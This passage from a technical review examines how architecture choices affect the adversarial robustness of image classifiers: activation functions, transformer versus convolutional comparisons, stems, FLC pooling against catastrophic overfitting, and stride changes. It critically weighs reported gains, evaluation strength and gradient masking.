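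The case for fixed functions is much weaker. Under ten-step training on CIFAR-10, SiLU's effect ranges from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 4. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven functions in a ResNet-18, including SiLU, GELU, softplus and Mish, and ReLU gave the best balance of robust and ordinary accuracy. This fits Yu and colleagues' table, in which ReLU beats SiLU and ELU and roughly equals GELU. None of the eleven came from a family with a tuned bend, so the comparison is little evidence about the 3-point gain.

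Other changes to training have effects of the same size. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.4 points by averaging the weights during training and 1.1 by switching to TRADES, both with ReLU. The gain from a smooth function may partly overlap with these, since weight averaging also reduces the harm from overfitting. But Yu and colleagues' gain appeared under three training methods, which counts against a complete overlap.

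The ImageNet gain of 9.3 points remains the largest and the least well tested. Xie and colleagues trained with a single attack step, and ReLU's corner should harm such an attack most because no later step can correct its errors. Training both ResNet-50 networks against a multi-step attack, with early stopping and a weight decay chosen separately for each activation function, would show how much of the gain remains under stronger training. Testing both with the full AutoAttack, and with PGD that uses a smooth slope for the ReLU network, would then measure the remaining gain without favouring either network.

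## Attention, convolutional stems and downsampling in trained robust networks

Researchers have also credited robustness to structural choices larger than replacing ReLU with GELU or SiLU, such as attention instead of convolution, a different stem, or a different downsampling method. These changes mostly use ordinary differentiable layers, so they are less likely than k-WTA or MeanSparse to mask gradients. But they also change how much computation the network does and which training recipe suits it, so it is harder to tell what caused a gain than when only the activation function changes.

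### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network computes each output value from a small window of its input. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and updates each token with information from all the others through a weighting scheme called attention.

In 2021 two groups reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. One argued that convolutions weaken a network against adversarial attacks, and the other found that transformers pretrained on very large datasets coped better with corrupted and unusual images. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that the comparisons were unfair because they often set a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters against a ViT-B transformer with about 86 million, and because the networks differed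 in training data, number of epochs and augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

Bai and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, on ImageNet for 100 epochs. On unaltered images, the ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy and DeiT-S reached 76.8%. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet-50 had 17.8%, so the transformer had a small lead without adversarial training. At the usual limit of 4/255, both fell to 0%.

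They then trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 adversarially against one PGD step at 4/255, but could not use the same recipe for both. DeiT-S normally needs heavy augmentation, which made its adversarial training collapse to about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Gradually strengthening the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. With the ResNet's optimiser and light augmentation, DeiT-S trained stably but lost 8.4 points under 100-step PGD. The ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with its augmentation. Each network therefore kept its own recipe, and the only part of the transformer that helped the ResNet-50 was its GELU activation function.

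| Network | Activation | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 34.19% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.98% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 41.03% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The transformer led the ReLU network by 8.1 points under 100-step PGD and 9.1 points under AutoAttack. A gain from gradient masking would usually shrink under the stronger attack, but this one grew. The transformer was more robust than the ReLU ResNet-50, but attention was not the reason, since changing only the ResNet-50's activation function reduced the gap to 0.01 points. One-step training may also have widened the original gap, since it probably handicaps ReLU more than multi-step training does.

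Bai and colleagues found a similar misattribution with an attack that pastes up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of the augmentation methods used to train DeiT-S raised its accuracy to 52.4%. One of them, CutMix, pastes part of one training image into another, which resembles the attack.

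### The transformer's lead at other norms

The two networks are much less alike when the attacker faces a limit that was absent from training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, ran AutoAttack on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S from Bai and colleagues' study. The ResNet-50 appears to be the GELU version, since its accuracies nearly match those in the table. Besides the ℓ∞ limit, they used two others:

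- An ℓ2 limit of 2 on the Euclidean length of the change, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, this allows only 1.3/255 per colour value, but the attacker can concentrate it on part of the image.
- An ℓ1 limit of 75 on the sum of all the absolute changes. This lets the attacker move 75 of the image's 150,528 colour values across their whole range.

| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
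|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.54% | 18.16% | 3.90% |
| ViT-S | 36.56% | 41.40% | 21.82% |

The transformer's 23-point lead at ℓ2 is far too large to come from the choice of test images, but it does not require attention. ConvNeXt-T, a purely convolutional network that borrows several design choices from transformers, kept 45.32% at ℓ2 and 21.76% at ℓ1 when another group adversarially trained it. A ViT-S from a third group kept only 32.18% at ℓ2 and 10.54% at ℓ1, so the training recipe alone can change the same architecture's results by 9 points or more.

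The training recipe matters as much under the ℓ∞ limit. When Singh and colleagues trained a ViT-S from random weights with light augmentation, it reached 31.8% robust accuracy. It reached 44.0% when they started from a network that already classified ordinary images well, used heavy augmentation, and trained for 300 epochs instead of 50. The 12-point gain is larger than the gap between DeiT-S and the ReLU ResNet-50.

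### Replacing the patch stem

Singh and colleagues also tested the layers that turn the image into tokens. A standard vision transformer uses a patch stem, a single 16 × 16 convolution with stride 16, so the patches do not overlap. It turns a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of tokens. A convolutional stem reaches the same grid in four steps, each a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 2 followed by normalisation and GELU. The side of the grid shrinks from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14, and neighbouring tokens share some pixels. ConvNeXt starts from 4 × 4 patches, so its convolutional stem needs only two such convolutions.

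They trained three kinds of small network with each stem, against two steps of APGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The third kind, isotropic ConvNeXt, keeps the transformer's fixed grid of tokens but mixes them with convolutions instead of attention. These are the AutoAttack results on 5,000 images after 300 epochs:

| Network | Stem | Unaltered images | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
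| ViT-S | Patch | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

At the limit used in training, the stem added 4.1 points to the transformer, 1.7 to the isotropic network and 0.9 to ConvNeXt-T. An accuracy near 50% on 5,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gain for ConvNeXt-T could be noise. The stem added 0.10 points to the medium-sized ConvNeXt, 0.04 to the large one, and 1.6 and 2.6 to larger transformers.

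The gains at the unseen limits are much larger, between 9.6 and 13.0 points in the table, but they shrink on bigger networks. At ℓ2, the medium ConvNeXt gained 7.0 points, the large ConvNeXt 1.5, and the two larger transformers 1.5 and 2.2. Both of those transformers became less robust at ℓ1, by 1.1 and 1.9 points. Singh and colleagues trained these larger pairs for only 50 epochs, but the small ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T gained almost 10 points at ℓ2 after 50 epochs, so training length does not explain the difference. They also tried the reverse swap on InternImage, whose original design includes a convolutional stem. Switching to a patch stem left ℓ∞ accuracy unchanged at 47.0% and lowered accuracy at the other two limits by 1.3 and 1.4 points.

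Masking is an unlikely explanation. The new stem is deterministic and consists of convolutions, normalisation and a smooth activation, and attacks under all three limits have to differentiate through it. If masking in the stem had added 10 points at ℓ2, it would probably have added more than 0.9 points at ℓ∞ on the same ConvNeXt-T. Training also used label smoothing, which produced a false gain under PGD in Ma and colleagues' experiments, but setting it to 0, 0.1 or 0.2 changed the robust accuracy of two networks by at most 0.2 points. However, the evaluation gives only the combined AutoAttack score for each network and includes no attack designed for the stem.

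Some of the gain may come from added computation or pretraining rather than the stem's design. The stem adds 8.1% more computation and 3.3% more parameters to ViT-S, though only 2.9% and 0.1% to ConvNeXt-T. The patch-stem networks began adversarial training from published weights, but none existed for the new stem, so those networks received up to 100 further epochs of ordinary training. In a control where both versions started from random weights, the stem added 2.6 points at ℓ∞ to ViT-S, 1.8 to the isotropic network and 0.5 to ConvNeXt-T. The gains at ℓ2 were 3.7, 19.2 and 11.3 points. The stem therefore helps even without pretraining, but the pretraining probably accounts for some of the transformer's 4.1 points.

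It is less clear which property of the stem matters. On ConvNeXt-T, a single overlapping convolution 7 pixels wide gave 38.4% at ℓ2, about the same as the patch stem's 38.1%. Two convolutions gave 38.8% when the first was 7 pixels wide, 44.2% when it was 5 and 47.8% when it was 3. Overlap alone is therefore not enough. But the stems in this test started from random weights inside an otherwise pretrained network, and the difference between widths 5 and 3 almost disappeared once both networks had ordinary pretraining. Singh and colleagues call the reason for the gain at ℓ1 and ℓ2 an open question.

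### The design study behind RaWideResNet

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) also compared stems in *Robust Principles*, as one step in designing RaWideResNet. RaWideResNet is one of the two architectures whose MeanSparse versions later lost their gain under BPDA. They started from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Its stem is a 7 × 7 convolution followed by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Each step halves the height and width of the feature map. They trained every variant with a fast form of adversarial training and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at 4/255.

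| Stem | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 stem | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| 4 × 4 patches, no overlap | 55.40% | 31.68% |
| 4 × 4 windows, moving 3 pixels | 55.75% | 32.41% |
| 4 × 4 windows, moving 2 pixels | 56.58% | 32.83% |
| 4 × 4 windows, moving 1 pixel | 56.72% | 33.20% |
| Convolution, second halving postponed | 57.08% | 33.08% |

In the last row, they removed the max-pooling and let the first residual block do the second halving. Accuracy rose with each increase in overlap, and the postponed design beat the patch stem by 1.4 points. In ConvNeXt-T, by contrast, a single overlapping convolution hardly changed ℓ∞ accuracy (46.6%, compared with 46.5%). The two results used different networks and training recipes, and only Singh and colleagues used AutoAttack.

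Peng and colleagues then added four changes to the ResNet-50 one after another, training each version three times. Under the same PGD attack, accuracy rose from 30.59% to 39.65%:

- **Depth and width, +3.28 points.** They divided the number of channels by the number of blocks in each stage except the last and averaged the results. The average is 32 for a ResNet-50, and the best of their randomly sampled networks lay between 7.5 and 13.5. The new network has fewer channels and more blocks.
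- **Stem, +1.03 points.** This combines the postponed halving with an increase from 64 to 96 channels. On the original ResNet-50 these had added 2.49 and 1.47 points separately, so most of the stem's benefit overlaps with that of the new depth and width.
- **Squeeze-and-excitation, +1.53 points.** This module averages each channel over the image, computes a weight for each channel from the averages, and multiplies the channel by it.
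- **SiLU instead of ReLU, +3.22 points.**

A 1.5-point gain under ten-step PGD is weak evidence that squeeze-and-excitation improves robustness. The A3 module also rescales channels, and most of the gain from switching it on disappeared under AutoAttack, so the squeeze-and-excitation gain could disappear too.

The evidence for the complete design is better. With standard adversarial training on ImageNet, the modified ResNet-50 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 34.96% to 44.14%. This is a gain of 9.2 points, compared with 8.8 under 100-step PGD. Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD by 4.0 points for the original network and 3.6 for the new one, so there is no sign that PGD worked worse on the new design. The new version of a wider, 101-layer network gained 6.9 points with fewer parameters (104 million instead of 127 million).

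However, parameter counts do not reflect the extra computation. RobArch-S, an earlier design by the same group, has about as many parameters as a ResNet-50 but needs 6.3 billion operations per image, compared with the ResNet-50's 4.1 billion. If the newer design is similar, extra computation may explain part of its gain, and a wider or deeper ResNet with the same number of operations would be a fairer baseline.

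On CIFAR-10 the gains under AutoAttack ranged from 0.31 points for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES to 3.51 points for the same network with standard adversarial training. The largest network, RaWideResNet-70-16, improved on its baseline by 0.38 points, from 70.69% to 71.07%, when both trained with 50 million synthetic images. That difference is 38 test images, so a second training run might have reversed it. In April 2026 this network still ranked above its MeanSparse version on RobustBench, so no listed attack had brought it below 68.94%.

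### Aliasing and low-frequency pooling

Networks shrink their feature maps in several places, including the stem. They usually do this by keeping every second value in each direction, which can turn a fine pattern into a coarse one, an effect called aliasing. For example, a row of alternating values 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on becomes 1, 1, 1, the same as a row of all 1s would. If an attacker adds a fine pattern that survives to such a layer, the following layers may receive it as a broad change in the picture.

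Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, proposed a pooling layer that prevents this, called FLC pooling. For each channel, it does the following:

1. It applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the feature map as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
2. It keeps only the waves that the smaller map can represent. For a 32 × 32 map these are the 16 × 16 lowest frequencies.
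3. It transforms them back, which gives a 16 × 16 map.

The row of alternating 1s and −1s becomes all zeros, which matches its true average. Older anti-aliasing layers blur the feature map before downsampling, which weakens the high frequencies but doesn't remove them entirely.

FLC pooling adds little robustness to a network with ordinary training. On a ResNet-18 variant trained on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 1/255 from 7.15% to 10.00%. The main claim of Grabinski and colleagues is about training against the one-step attack FGSM.

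### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training takes little compute but can fail abruptly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. For some epochs the network becomes more robust to both FGSM and PGD. Then its accuracy under PGD falls towards zero while its accuracy under FGSM keeps rising. The network has learned to mask its gradients, as Tramèr and colleagues' Inception v3 did after one-step training.

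Grabinski and colleagues used FGSM to train CIFAR-10 networks that downsample in different ways. They tested the networks at 8/255 with FGSM, PGD (50 steps and 10 restarts), and AutoAttack.

| Network | Downsampling | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant | Ordinary | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 variant | Ordinary, early stopping | 82.88% | 61.71% | 11.82% | 3.76% |
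| ResNet-18 variant | Blur before downsampling | 86.24% | 78.36% | 1.33% | 0.06% |
| ResNet-18 variant | FLC pooling | 84.81% | 58.25% | 38.41% | 36.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 86.67% | 83.64% | 1.64% | 0.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary, early stopping | 82.29% | 56.36% | 31.26% | 28.54% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | FLC pooling | 84.93% | 53.81% | 39.48% | 38.37% |

The ordinary ResNet-18 variant lost only 0.4 points of accuracy under FGSM but lost all its accuracy under AutoAttack. With FGSM alone, FLC pooling would have looked like the worst choice in the table for both networks, although it was the most robust under AutoAttack. Unlike the new components in the earlier cases, which masked gradients, FLC pooling seems to stop the network from learning to mask them.

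FLC pooling is a linear operation with an exact derivative, and the FLC networks' accuracy was only 1.7 and 1.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the 37% and 38% are unlikely to be far too high. The additional black-box tests are much less informative. Grabinski and colleagues ran Square Attack separately at ε = 1/255, where the FLC network kept 81.40% accuracy and the collapsed network with ordinary downsampling kept 78.04%. This test therefore barely separates a robust network from one with no robustness at 8/255. Adversarial examples transferred from two weakly robust networks left the FLC network with 83.64% and 80.49% accuracy, which is also little evidence.

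The FLC network's results on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, cannot be right as printed. The network kept 49.61% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 38.39% under FGSM. A fault in the set-up, such as a perturbation limit on the wrong pixel scale, seems the more likely cause, because a strong ensemble of attacks should not do 11 points worse than a single gradient step. Grabinski and colleagues instead suggest that AutoAttack is tuned to the CIFAR datasets and is weaker on this one. The best upper bound on the network's robust accuracy is the 36.28% it kept under PGD.

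The FLC pooling network trained with FGSM is far more robust than the collapsed networks, but it reached only 38.41% robust accuracy, compared with 40.35% for an ordinary ResNet-18 variant trained with multi-step PGD. The table with these numbers labels them as AutoAttack results, but the 38.41% is the PGD result from the table above, so the 40.35% is probably a PGD result too. FLC pooling mainly saves time, since an epoch took 34.5 seconds instead of 115.4. Showing that it also makes a network more robust would require training networks with and without FLC pooling against multi-step PGD.

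The CIFAR-100 results give some support for a separate benefit, since FLC pooling raised AutoAttack accuracy from 11.13% to 15.40% even though none of the networks collapsed. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling and FGSM training reached 27.29% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 26.24% for another group's one-step model and 34.96% for one trained with a multi-step attack. The training recipes differed, so the 1-point lead over the one-step model is weak evidence that the pooling helped.

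It is also uncertain whether removing the aliasing is what prevents the collapse. Grabinski and colleagues observed that aliasing increased as networks overfitted, and that blurring, which only partly reduces aliasing, did not prevent the collapse. But when they reintroduced aliased values by adding the ordinary downsampled map alongside the low-frequency one, accuracy under PGD was 38.30%, almost the same as the 38.41% without them. A clean low-frequency path may therefore be enough, even if the network also receives aliased values. Other researchers prevent the collapse without changing the architecture, for example with GradAlign, an extra loss term that flattens the loss surface.

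### Larger feature maps and LayerAttack

A network can also keep its feature maps large by downsampling less. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) changed only the strides of a ResNet-18, that is, how many positions the window moves between outputs. The original strides of its four stages, 1-2-2-2, reduce a 32 × 32 image to a 4 × 4 map before the final average pooling. Strides of 1-1-2-2 leave an 8 × 8 map, so the pooling averages 64 values per channel instead of 16. The number of weights stays the same.

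Their argument is that averaging more values cancels more of the disturbance. If a perturbation changes each value in an H × W map by a random amount between a and b, with mean zero and independently of the others, the probability that the average changes by at least γ is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2HW\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

For γ equal to a fifth of the range b − a, the bound is 0.56 for a 4 × 4 map and 0.012 for an 8 × 8 map. For max-pooling, the corresponding bound gets worse as the map grows. However, an attacker's changes are not random, and if they push all 64 values in the same direction, averaging cancels nothing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not meet the independence assumption, and they rely on their experiments.

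They trained both versions on CIFAR-10 with several forms of adversarial training. The table shows five of them at ε = 8/255:

| Training method | PGD-20, strides 1-2-2-2 | PGD-20, strides 1-1-2-2 | AutoAttack, strides 1-2-2-2 | AutoAttack, strides 1-1-2-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.80% | 53.24% | 48.72% | 49.83% |
| TRADES | 53.50% | 55.37% | 49.71% | 51.24% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 55.90% | 57.14% | 51.84% | 53.51% |
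| DAJAT | 57.61% | 58.55% | 52.76% | 54.14% |
| FAT | 43.90% | 42.55% | 41.56% | 40.93% |

The new strides did worse only with FAT. Xu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, and choosing the best checkpoint turned the loss into a gain of 0.85 points. Eight training variants improved by 0.7 to 1.7 points under AutoAttack, and seven of them gained more than they did under 20-step PGD. Xu and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method, and every improvement except the one for FAT was statistically significant. Few architecture papers do this, and it makes gains of about one point much more credible.

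They also designed an attack of their own to rule out masked gradients. LayerAttack looks for the permitted change δ that moves the last feature map g(x) as far as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2^2$$

A second version of LayerAttack maximises the change after pooling. The 1-1-2-2 network kept 75.71% accuracy under 50 steps of one version and 77.12% under 50 steps of the other. It kept 55.37% under ordinary 20-step PGD, so for at least 20% of the test images, PGD succeeds where LayerAttack fails. A large change in the features need not move the image towards another class. When LayerAttack's objective was combined with cross-entropy, its best weight was close to zero, which makes the combined attack essentially plain PGD.

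An attack this weak cannot show that a defence is sound, but there is other evidence against masking. A smaller stride adds no new kind of operation for an attack to differentiate, accuracy falls to zero as ε grows, and the gain is generally larger under AutoAttack.

The evidence that later downsampling caused the gain is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. With a stride of 1 in the second stage, the last three stages process four times as many positions, so the network does about three times as much computation for each image. More computation does not always help, since strides of 1-1-1-2 require even more but gave 54.96% accuracy under PGD with TRADES training, slightly less than the 55.37% for 1-1-2-2. Still, a wider 1-2-2-2 network with the same computation as the 1-1-2-2 network might also have gained a point or two. Xu and colleagues note that the WideResNets common in robustness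 research already downsample in the 1-1-2-2 pattern, so those networks would not gain from this change.

The best strides also depend on image size. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 128 × 128 pixels, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 47.13% with strides of 2-2-2-2, 46.85% with 1-2-2-2 and 47.80% with 2-1-2-2. The last two produce final feature maps of the same size, and Xu and colleagues attribute their difference in accuracy to the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence one output value, which grows faster when the network downsamples early. They did not report AutoAttack results for these networks.
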